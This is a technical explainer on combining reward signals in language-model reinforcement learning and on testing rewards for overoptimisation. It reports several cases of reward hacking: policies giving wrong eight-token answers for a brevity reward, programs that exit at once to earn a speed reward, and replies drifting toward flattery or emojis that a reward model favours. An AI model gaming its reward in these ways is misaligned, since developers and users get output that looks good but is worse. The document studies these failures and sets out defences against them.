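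The gate gives no credit below the threshold and allows ordinary trade-offs above it. ExTra's novelty bonus is a gate because only correct solutions can earn it. Small errors in the quality score matter a great deal near the threshold, since an answer with a quality of 0.49 gets nothing while one with 0.51 gets full credit. If every rollout for a prompt fails, they all score 0 and provide no training signal.

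A cap limits how far one signal can compensate for the others. B's novelty above 0.5 adds nothing to its reward, so A scores higher, but B could still outscore A if its quality improved.

A constraint usually applies to the policy's average, not to each answer. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time has an average quality of 0.6, and any more novel mix of the two would fall below the limit. Half the users would therefore get the strange slogan, which is acceptable for slogans but would not be for medical advice. Training enforces the quality limit with a multiplier μ, which rises when average quality is too low and falls when it is above the limit. Leaving aside the cost limit, which neither answer breaks, the reward for each answer is n + μ(q − 0.6). At μ = 1.5 both answers get a reward of 0.6, so training doesn't push the policy towards either one.

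### How group normalisation magnifies a small bonus

A sensible formula can still go wrong when the optimiser normalises its output. Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem are all correct and earn a reward of 1 each, plus style bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The mean is 1.015, and the answers differ from it by −0.015, −0.005, 0.005 and 0.015. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.015^2+0.005^2+0.005^2+0.015^2}{4}}\approx 0.0112$$

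and dividing by it gives the best answer an advantage of 0.015/0.0112, or about 1.34. (Software that divides by 3 instead of 4 under the root gets 1.16.) The bonus was at most 3% of the reward, but it drives the entire update for this prompt. A smaller bonus would have the same effect, as with the effort charge in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*.

If the answer without a bonus had been wrong, the rewards would be 0, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. After normalisation, the wrong answer would get −1.73 and the correct ones 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60. The bonus therefore has little effect on hard prompts but is decisive on prompts the policy has mastered.

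Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, describe this effect in a real training set-up. They rewarded a small Qwen model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own samples, and adjusted the reward of those answers by at most 0.05 depending on how the model's uncertainty varied along the solution. When all the samples agreed, only the adjustment separated their rewards, and normalisation nearly cancelled out its small weight. This can be useful, since the model would otherwise learn nothing from such a group, and average accuracy on four benchmarks was about two points higher than without the adjustment. But normalisation would magnify a meaningless bonus just as much, so their comparison with random scores is an important control.

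There are several ways to stop the magnification. The table applies them to the four correct answers.

| Procedure | Advantages of the four answers |
|---|---|
| Add the bonus, then normalise the sum | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Add the bonus, then subtract the mean without dividing | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |
| Normalise the task reward, then add the bonus minus its mean | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |
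| Normalise both separately, with a weight of 0.1 on the bonus | −0.134, −0.045, 0.045, 0.134 |

Adding the bonus after normalisation keeps it as small as the developer intended, but the developer has to choose its size carefully because it is added to advantages that are usually around 1. Normalising the bonus separately lets its weight control how much it counts again, but discards its raw size, so a spread of 0.0001 counts as much as a spread of 0.1. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains on tasks without checkable answers, standardises two bonuses and adds each with a weight of 0.1 to a score from pairwise comparisons.

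### Normalising each signal separately

The best-known version of separate normalisation is GDPO, from NVIDIA. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group, add the results using the chosen weights, and then normalise once more across the whole batch:

$$A_j=\sum_{k}w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

Here r<sub>k,j</sub> is reward k for rollout j, and the mean and standard deviation run over the rollouts for the same prompt. The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. But if the policy has solved nearly every prompt in the batch, this step also cancels the bonus's weight again, because the bonus then accounts for most of the spread.

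Liu and colleagues argue mainly that normalising the sum of several rewards discards information. Suppose there are two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. If one rollout earns one reward and the other earns none, normalising the sum gives advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. The advantages are the same if the better rollout earns both rewards. Normalising each reward separately before adding doubles the advantages in this second case to 1.41 and −1.41. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves the general result that a method that adds rewards before normalising can't distinguish between combinations with the same weighted total.

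*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that adding rewards before normalising them can also magnify noise when two rewards conflict. Suppose two answers score 0.80 and 0.60 for quality, and 0.19 and 0.40 for brevity. The totals are 0.99 and 1.00, and normalising them pushes the model towards the second answer as strongly as if the gap were large. If the two rewards are instead normalised separately and weighted equally, they cancel out.

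In a test where small Qwen models learned to call software tools, GDPO raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted output from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. The seemingly simpler fix of leaving out the division by the spread produced no correctly formatted output. *Two is better than one* (2026) also supports normalising signals separately. In its experiments, when two signals were combined before normalising, one outweighed the other roughly tenfold in the gradient and accuracy fell.

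*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), however, argues that separate normalisation is still a hidden form of weighting, and that conflicting preferences still interfere in the gradient. *What Broke & Why* reports that the method failed in its runs, which used one or a few processors.

### When an easy reward crowds out a hard one

Signals on the same scale can still differ in how easy they are to earn. A short answer is easier to produce than a correct answer to a hard problem. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In their training curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

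Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 had little effect. Answers to hard problems clearly got longer only when the weight was 0.25. A gate that let only correct answers earn the length reward worked better. The table shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition, with and without this gate.

| Training | Problems solved | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
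| Sum normalised, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate normalisation, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Sum normalised, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, both methods lowered the model's score on AIME but raised its scores on the other four mathematics tests by up to four points. The gate brought AIME accuracy back up but also made long answers more common. Using it is the right choice if correctness is the requirement.

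In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model to explain why a policy favours the easier of two rewards. The policy either guesses briefly or tries to solve the problem. A guess always earns the brevity reward and is right with probability η. An attempt to solve the problem is both short and right with probability η; otherwise it is too long, and is right with probability ρ. Suppose η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. Guessing earns an average of 1 for brevity and 0.10 for correctness, a total of 1.10. Solving earns 0.10 for brevity and 0.91 for correctness, a total of 1.01. The policy learns to guess, even if it starts out solving problems nine times as often as it guesses. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that this happens from any starting point under every rule that treats the two rewards alike, provided η and ρ are below 1.

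With a gate, brevity counts only if the answer is right. Guessing then earns 0.20 and solving still earns 1.01.

In the same model, if brevity is given a smaller weight w, guessing earns (1 − η)(w − ρ) more than solving, where ρ is the policy's success rate on the problem. In terms of average reward, the weight is therefore safe only if it is below ρ. With a weight of 0.25, solving has the higher average reward on a problem the policy solves half the time, but guessing has the higher average reward on one it solves 10% of the time. This fits Li and colleagues' findings that lower weights delayed the collapse without preventing it, and that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

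In their experiments, a Qwen model with four billion weights received one reward for correct mathematics and another for brevity. When trained on the plain sum of the two, it solved 22.0% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 58.1% when trained with the gate. With the gate, its answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. On one problem, a smaller model trained on the sum gave a wrong answer with no working, in eight tokens. In programming, models earned a speed reward by writing programs that exited immediately. Constraints and separate normalisation failed in much the same way as the sum.

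The tasks differ, so this result need not contradict Liu and colleagues'. A 4,000-token limit leaves room for most solutions, whereas the brevity reward in the eight-token example required fewer than 200 tokens. Normalising each reward separately fixes differences in scale but doesn't set which reward takes priority. Both groups got their best results by gating on correctness. *What Broke & Why* also gated on correctness when training a search agent, after the policy exploited a linear sum of rewards.

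Li and colleagues also offer a way to choose the gating signal when it isn't obvious. They train briefly on each signal alone and pick the one that changes the policy least, because they expect exploitable signals to change it a lot. The method selected correctness in every setting they tested. A chat developer shouldn't rely on it, because all these settings had an automatic check for correctness, whereas a reward model may have faults of its own.

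### Why fixed weights change their meaning

Weights that suit the model at the start of training can stop suiting it later. Suppose quality and novelty both have a weight of 1. At the start, quality scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.20 and novelty scores have one of 0.05, so quality has four times as much influence as novelty. Later, nearly every answer scores well on quality, so the standard deviation of quality scores falls to 0.04, while that of novelty scores rises to 0.10. Novelty now has 2.5 times as much influence as quality, although the weights are the same.

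Normalising each signal separately keeps these influences steady but changes how much a given score difference counts. A quality difference of 0.1 equals 0.5 standard deviations at the start of training and 2.5 later. If the remaining differences in quality are mostly errors in the reward model, training then reinforces those errors five times as strongly.

The right weight for a signal also changes as training proceeds. Rewarding length helps while answers are too short and does harm once they are long enough. Developers can therefore adjust the weights during training, as the next two systems do in different ways.

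### Suggesting the next edit to an image

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, describe a feature of Qwen App, Alibaba's chat product. After a user creates or edits an image, the model writes about six short suggestions for the next edit, and the app shows three of them at random. The team fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights on prepared lists, then trained it with five rewards:

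- Click preference is the average score from a reward model trained on about 164,000 pairs. Each pair sets a suggestion that a user clicked against one displayed above it that the user passed over, because the user had probably seen both.
- Validity is 1 if the list has the right format, five to seven suggestions and only permitted types of edit, and 0 otherwise.
- Likelihood is the average log-probability of the list under the fine-tuned model, which discourages strange text.
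- Length is 1 for a suggestion that fits the display and falls to 0 as it grows. For a change to the whole image, the fall runs from 11 Chinese characters to 17, so 14 characters earn 0.5. Suggestions that name a visible object get slightly more room.
- Diversity is 1 minus the similarity of the two most alike suggestions in the list.

The initial weights were 1 for clicks and validity, 0.3 for likelihood, and 0.5 for length and diversity. The team normalised each reward separately over eight lists per image. The last two weights then changed after every batch:

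$$\lambda\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}(\lambda+0.1\,\delta,\;0,\;1)$$

Here δ is the target minus the running average. The target for the length reward was an average of at least 0.80. If the running average is 0.60, δ is 0.20 and the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Once the average passes 0.80, the weight falls. The limit of 1 matters because strong pressure for diversity can make the model invent objects to make its suggestions differ.

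The validity reward is one term in a weighted sum, although Zhang and colleagues call it a gate. An invalid list loses its validity, length and diversity scores but keeps its click score. Because each reward is normalised separately, the penalty for an invalid list also depends on how common failures are. The gap in normalised validity scores between valid and invalid lists is 2.83 points if one list in eight is invalid, and 1.87 if four are.

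When the team optimised the click reward without the likelihood and diversity rewards, the click score rose steadily, but the model came to offer much the same generic edits for nearly every image. Reuse across images reached 99.9%, while repetition within a list was only 0.1%, so the diversity reward alone would not have detected the problem. The click model also scored padded wording higher in all ten pairs that tested for it.

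Eight experts rated suggestions from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. The table gives the average gain over a prompted model with no special training. Each row adds to the row above.

| Training | Gain in expert rating | Suggestions that don't fit the image | Repetition within lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.42 | 3.0% | 17.2% |
| Click, validity, likelihood and length rewards | 0.47 | 4.4% | 28.1% |
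| Diversity reward | 0.48 | 4.0% | 19.1% |
| Separate normalisation and adaptive weights | 0.51 | 3.7% | 11.9% |
| Check against the image | 0.56 | 0.9% | 8.8% |

Normalisation and adaptive weights were introduced together, so the main table doesn't show how much each contributed. A side experiment on diversity helps separate their effects. Penalising average similarity left repetition at about 28% to 30%, because one duplicate pair has little effect on an average over 15 pairs. Penalising the most similar pair instead cut repetition to 20.8%, and adding the adaptive weight cut it to 9.6%.

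The largest single improvement came from adding a sixth reward. None of the original five checked whether an edit was possible, so the model could suggest removing a hat from someone who isn't wearing one. The sixth reward comes from a separate vision model, which lists what is in the image before it reads the suggestions, then checks that everything an edit needs is present and that the image doesn't already show the requested change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from another company, measured the error rates in the table, and experts largely confirmed its verdicts.

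In a two-week trial with millions of users, the five-reward version raised clicks by 33.5% and the share of their images that users kept by 7.5%, compared with the prompted model. Fine-tuning alone had raised the share kept by 13.7%, so optimising for clicks had made the suggestions more tempting but less useful. With the sixth reward, clicks rose by 32.7% and the share kept by 16.3%. Reweighting the first five signals could not have directly rewarded the property the sixth measured, because none of the five measured it.

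### Holding each signal at its useful level

Adaptive weights need targets, which Zhang and colleagues set by judgement. Earlier work tried to measure them. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) looks for each signal's proxy point, the level beyond which a higher score goes with a worse result on the gold measure.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with the real next line, and the other measured whether the model's line had the same purpose as the real one, such as asking a question. The gold measure was an average of other automatic text scores. When they trained on one reward at a time, the gold score rose and then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of reward levels differed from the levels where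 the gold score peaked in the separate runs. They estimated the best pair by fitting a surface to the gold scores.

Training then keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while each reward reaches its proxy point θ<sub>i</sub>:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\sum_i\mu_i\,(v_i-\theta_i)$$

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the original model, v<sub>i</sub> is the policy's average score on reward i, and μ<sub>i</sub> is that reward's multiplier. While v<sub>i</sub> is below θ<sub>i</sub>, the multiplier grows and gives the reward more weight. Once v<sub>i</sub> reaches θ<sub>i</sub>, the multiplier shrinks. In this version the score can still drift above the proxy point. A stricter version allows negative multipliers, which push an excessive score back down.

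Both versions beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, and the stricter one did slightly better by the end. The comparison was fair in one respect: PPO's weights came from ten trial runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. When training ran three times as long, the stricter version remained more stable than PPO. Setting the levels 10% too low made early progress faster but the final result worse, and setting them 10% too high brought overoptimisation back. Another variant, which maximised the weighted sum while keeping each reward below its proxy point, did less well, probably because the competing aims made training unstable.

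Finding the levels takes many runs, so the team also tried a search that adjusts them during a single run, using occasional gold scores. The search worked well, but it may have started close to a good answer because there were only two rewards and a narrow range of sensible levels.

The method can guide design, but it is not a proven recipe. The model was tiny, no person rated the answers, and the levels are only as good as the gold measure used to find them. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies seen in training, not for the final policy, which is the one a developer would release. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) works on convergence for the final policy, using minimum scores as constraints. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via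 Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the constrained method to a single learned reward model, which is closer to how developers train chat models, but it also needed a gold model to find the proxy point.

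## Testing a reward before, during and after training

Sensible weights and gates don't guarantee that a reward works, so a developer has to test it. A few days of reading before training can catch mistakes that might otherwise reach users.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The developer samples several answers from the starting model for each of a few hundred prompts. Careful readers who can't see the proxy scores pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer counts how often the proxy agrees with them. If it agrees on 70% of 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so telling two similar rewards apart takes a larger sample.

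Both answers must be to the same prompt because group normalisation discards any difference in score between prompts. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model for Meta's character chatbots gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations. When they chose the prompts with the lowest average scores as the difficult ones, role-play and romantic conversations were over-represented by a factor of four. They switched to choosing prompts where the scores of several replies varied most. A test that pooled scores across prompts would have measured the bias against long conversations along with the reward model's ability to judge replies.

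Noisy labels can hide a real improvement. If 30% of the test labels are wrong at random, a reward model that is right 75% of the time agrees with 60% of the labels. One that is right 85% of the time agrees with 64%, so a ten-point improvement in accuracy looks like four points.

In Nie and colleagues' experiment with three annotators per pair, the extra labels were needed for testing the reward model but made little difference in training. The benefit of training was clear only on test pairs where all three annotators agreed. On those pairs, a reward model that reads both replies together scored between 72.1% and 72.9%, whether it had learned from unanimous pairs alone, from every label including contradictory ones, or from a single random label per pair. The team warns that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training too.

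Unanimous pairs are also easier, so 72.9% overstates how well the model handles close calls. The pairs that divided the annotators are still useful, because a good proxy should give both answers in such a pair similar scores.

### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling is a light form of optimisation that needs no training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. If the gold score of the chosen answers falls as n grows, the proxy is unreliable among the answers it scores highest.

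A single pool of answers is enough to estimate the best-of-n result for every n up to the pool's size. Suppose four answers, ranked from highest to lowest proxy score, have gold scores of 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A random answer averages 0.50. The top-ranked answer has the higher proxy score in three of the six possible pairs, the second in two and the third in one, so the best of two averages (3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.6)/6 = 0.55. By the same method, the best of three averages 0.45, and the best of four is the top-ranked answer, at 0.30. Averaging over a few hundred prompts gives a usable curve of gold score against n.

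The developer should also read the winners alongside random answers from the same pool and count how often particular features appear in each group. If 40% of the winners open with praise for the question, compared with 10% of the pool, the reward probably favours praise. Rescoring the winners with the praise deleted would test this.

A good best-of-n result doesn't show that a reward is suitable for training, because best-of-n can choose only among answers the starting model already writes. Best-of-n also stays close to that model, while reinforcement learning can move much further away. Gao and colleagues measure the distance with the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.2 for the best of 64 answers and only 10 for the best of 60,000.

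They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so the proxy score is a better scale for comparing the two. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

### Why an accurate reward can train a worse model

In the four-answer example, the proxy orders four of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 67%, but the answer it scores highest is worse than a random one. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, whereas training amplifies the mistakes that raise the score. Suppose reward model A picks the wrong answer in a random 25% of pairs, so its mistakes follow no pattern that a policy could learn. Model B is wrong only in the 5% of pairs where the worse answer claims to be based on research. B is more accurate,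 but a policy trained on it can learn to claim research support in every answer.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fine-tuned a judge with 32 billion weights on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to decide which story was better. They treated this model as the gold judge and used it to label other pairs, on which they trained smaller judges. Some of these gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size.

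The team then trained policies on the judges' verdicts. At each step, the policy wrote two stories per prompt, and the judge chose between them. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The table shows results for a policy and judges with four billion weights each. The ratings are Elo scores, and on the usual scale a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons.

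| Judge used in training | Highest gold rating | Gold rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, trained | 961 | – |
| Reasoning, trained | 803 | 501 |
| Reasoning, untrained | – | 542 |

Training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but by step 460 the policy trained against it was rated below the policy trained against the untrained judge. A developer who had stopped earlier would have concluded that the trained judge was better, because its policy had the higher peak rating.

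The comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model from the same family, fine-tuned in the same way as the winning judges, so it may share their mistakes. A follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

A fixed test also goes out of date. Nie and colleagues' September 2024 reward model was right on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch of data but only 57.2% of those from October. In live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about chance. A model retrained with the October data scored 72.1% on that month's batch and 64.4% on its live chats.

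Accuracy near 50% is a good reason to reject a reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely more accurate than chance, and optimising against them improved the gold reward very little. Among rewards that are clearly better than chance, ranking by accuracy can mislead. Kim and Seo's formula, for example, trained a better policy than a more accurate reward model did.

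### Plotting the proxy against the gold reward

During training, the developer saves the policy at regular intervals, has each saved version answer the same held-out prompts, and plots the proxy and gold scores together. Ratings from careful human readers are the best gold measure, but people can rate only a few versions. A stronger judge or a second reward model can score the versions in between.

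Lambert describes a check from 2022 that takes little effort. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained the policy on one reward model and tracked its scores from the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. This check catches faults peculiar to one reward model, but not faults that both learn from the annotators, such as a preference for flattery.

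The developer should keep the version with the highest gold score, which may come from well before the end of the run. The highest of 40 noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the developer should score that version again on new prompts.

Gao and colleagues measured the shape of these curves in 2022, using GPT-3 models. A reward model with six billion weights served as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs, from which they trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gold reward followed

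$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and must be fitted to data. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how much the proxy misleads as the answers move away from those it was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

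For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and a proxy assumed to rise by 1.2 for each unit of d.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
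| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 answers. The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping slightly early loses little of the gain, and a developer with a noisy gold measure could easily miss the exact peak. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The formula for this curve fails very close to the starting model, where the curve's slope is infinite.

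Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then tested its prediction for 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. They also found that a policy with six billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty is less settled. In their runs, the penalty acted like early stopping, and the gold reward at a given distance was the same with or without it. But Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

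### What later work adds to these curves

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is below log(pM), the gain grows with the square root of K, as in the 2022 curves. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data can't support any further gain. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only about 0.7.

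To test the rule, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. But for the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the square root. The results therefore support the claim that the highest gold reward grows slowly with more data, but not this exact formula. Like the 2022 work, the experiments used no human preferences, and they reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a policy.

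Raychev and colleagues did train policies, and the fall from 803 to 501 shows that the gold reward can still rise and then drop with newer models and a different training method. The curves show a developer what to look for, but none of this work gives the coefficients for a new reward, so each run still needs its own gold measurements.

### Version 12 of Meta's character model

The best public account of overoptimisation in a released product concerns version 12 of the model behind Meta's AI characters. Before each release, Nie and colleagues computed a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the previous version's. They computed it separately for conversations with the public and for internal ones, in which annotators, researchers and content specialists tried the model.

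Successful versions typically had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%, just outside its margin of error. The team concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably.

Emoji use had also jumped, but the jump began with version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%, so more emojis alone didn't predict failure. The team changed its annotation guidelines and data mix, emoji use fell, and version 13 raised depth by 19.4%.

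Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the limit, although elsewhere in their report they give 70%. They also treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

The limit applies to each step between versions, so the total change can be much larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. Five such steps add up to 2.03, so the last version would beat the original about 88% of the time. A total change this large is reasonable only if the team refits the reward model between steps, as Meta's did.

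Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning suggests why refitting the reward model helps. Splitting the distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold reward. They derived this by assuming that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, but did not test it.

One failed release is weak evidence for a threshold. The team set the limit after seeing version 12 and changed the annotation and data at the same time, so the limit may not have caused the later successes. The product is also unusual, because people use these characters mainly for entertainment. A noisier reward model would give a lower win rate for the same real improvement, so another developer should base its limit on its own past releases. The gap between the two win rates is probably the more useful warning for other products, since a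 developer watching only user traffic would have expected version 12 to be a great success.

### Tracking style features

To catch such changes earlier, Nie and colleagues track what they call artifact features. A feature can be a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply contains "I feel like", or a number, such as its emoji count. They compare each feature in three places:

- in chosen and rejected replies in the preference data
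- in the candidate replies that rejection sampling accepts and rejects
- in the model's own replies after each stage of training

If the chosen replies in the preference data contain more emojis than the rejected ones, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to replies with emojis. If the data is balanced but emoji use rises after reinforcement learning, the cause is probably the reward model or the training prompts. OpenAI's audit of "goblin" made a similar comparison, but only after users had complained.

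Removing a feature from the text that a reward model scores may not stop the policy from producing more of it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring, so the reward model couldn't reward them directly. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the earlier turns in the training prompts, whose style the policy imitates. Emojis may also accompany cheerful wording, which the reward model could still reward. Rerunning the experiment with emojis removed from the earlier turns as well would help to separate the two explanations.

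The team now cleans the training prompts too. A program that removed overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from prompts and fine-tuning data reduced repetitive phrases by 60% in live traffic. A fixed list of features can't catch a new habit, so the developer has to keep adding to the list. Reading samples is still the best way to find out what to add.

### What an A/B test can and can't show

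Because an A/B test assigns users at random, it can show that a new model caused a change in behaviour. A test of a reward should compare two models that differ only in the reward, as Meta's experiment with different weights on hearts did. Most of the character model's releases changed more than the reward, so their test results show the effect of the whole update.

A seven-day test can't rule out a novelty effect, which may even hide a loss. Suppose 20% of the old model's users are active each week for four weeks, compared with 24%, 21%, 19% and 18% of the new model's users. The new model is 20% ahead in the first week but 10% behind by the fourth.

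An average can also hide harm to a small group. A developer needs separate tests for the faults a reward could cause, as was the case with the GPT-4o update, and failing one of these tests should be enough to stop a release.

### Predicting an A/B test before running it

A/B tests are slow, and a product has room for only so many. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe a system at Meta that predicts the results without showing the new model to users. They break the prediction into three links and advise checking them in order:

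1. **Label and outcome.** The behaviour that the predictor learns has to represent what the A/B test measures. Their label is whether a user starts a new session within six hours, while the test measures engagement over seven days.
2. **Predictor and new answers.** The predictor learns from logged answers, so it may misjudge the answers of a model that writes differently.
3. **Test conversations and experiment.** The fixed conversations, and the way the system averages their scores, have to preserve the differences that appear among real users.

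Each candidate model answers 4,832 fixed prompts taken from real conversations, and the predictor scores the answers. A formula fitted to past experiments then combines the difference in score with three other features. One is the capability tier, a rough label for whether the new model is weaker than, equal to or stronger than the current one. The system resamples the scores 10,000 times and makes a prediction only if the resulting 95% interval excludes zero.

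Li and colleagues froze the formula and tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. In the table, a prediction counts as correct if it matches a statistically clear effect in the A/B test. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of clear effects that the system found.

| Models compared | Method | Predictions | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
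|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | Predictor's score alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| Different tiers (35) | Full formula | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| Same tier (78) | Predictor's score alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| Same tier (78) | Full formula | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

Overall, the formula raised F1 from 34.3% to 81.1%, but nearly all of the gain came from comparisons between tiers. In those comparisons, the predictor usually got the direction of the effect wrong, and the tier label corrected it. This is hard to reconcile with the framework's rule that a later link can't repair an earlier one, and the correction could fail if the next tier of models affects users differently. Developers mostly compare versions within one tier, where the formula's small advantage could be due to chance, but none of its predictions there got the direction wrong. The other 17 were cases in which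 the A/B test found no clear effect.

Making no prediction in close cases also helped. In an earlier set of experiments, predictions based on the score alone were in the wrong direction 8 times when close cases were skipped, and 18 times when every comparison had to have a prediction.

Longer conversations may also improve the test. In an exploratory study, 250 well-chosen conversations, each continued for three simulated turns, gave an F1 of 79.8%, compared with 77.6% for 5,000 conversations scored once. On a broader set, the gain from simulated turns was too uncertain to confirm.

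Li and colleagues recommend the system for deciding which models to test, not which to release. Users can return quickly after a failed answer, just as they can talk for longer after one. The evidence comes from models that were not trained to raise the predictor's score, so a developer who used the predictor as a reward would have to validate it again.

Predicting long-term outcomes requires a different tool, the surrogate index, which Li and colleagues mention as related work but don't use. The developer uses data from users whose long-term behaviour is already known to fit a formula that predicts that behaviour from several early measures, then applies the formula to the early results of a new A/B test. Unlike Meta's system, this method therefore requires users who have tried the model.

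Suppose that, based on past data, the estimated chance that a user still uses the product after six months is 0.10 + 0.05 × active days in the first week − 0.03 × corrections in that week. A new model raises average active days from 2.0 to 2.4 and average corrections from 1.0 to 1.2. The estimated chance then rises by 0.020 − 0.006 = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

The method assumes that the early measures capture every way the new model affects the later outcome. Flattery that attracts users this week but loses their trust in three months would break that assumption. Conversation length alone would have been a poor index for the Chai app, where the longest conversations weren't associated with the best retention. Keeping a small random group of users on the old model for several months lets developers measure the real outcome and correct the index.

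### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy agrees with readers across prompts but not between answers to one prompt | It scores the topic or the length of the conversation | Refit it on pairs of answers to the same prompt |
| The gold score falls as n grows in best-of-n | The proxy misjudges the answers it scores highest | Collect comparisons among those answers before training |
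| Best-of-n winners share a phrase or format | The reward favours a surface feature | Remove the feature, rescore the answers and correct the reward |
| The proxy rises while the gold score stalls or falls | Overoptimisation | Return to the version with the best gold score and refit the reward model on current answers |
| The win rate is far above that of past releases, or differs sharply between sources of traffic | The policy has overfitted the reward model | Delay the release and have people compare replies from both sources |
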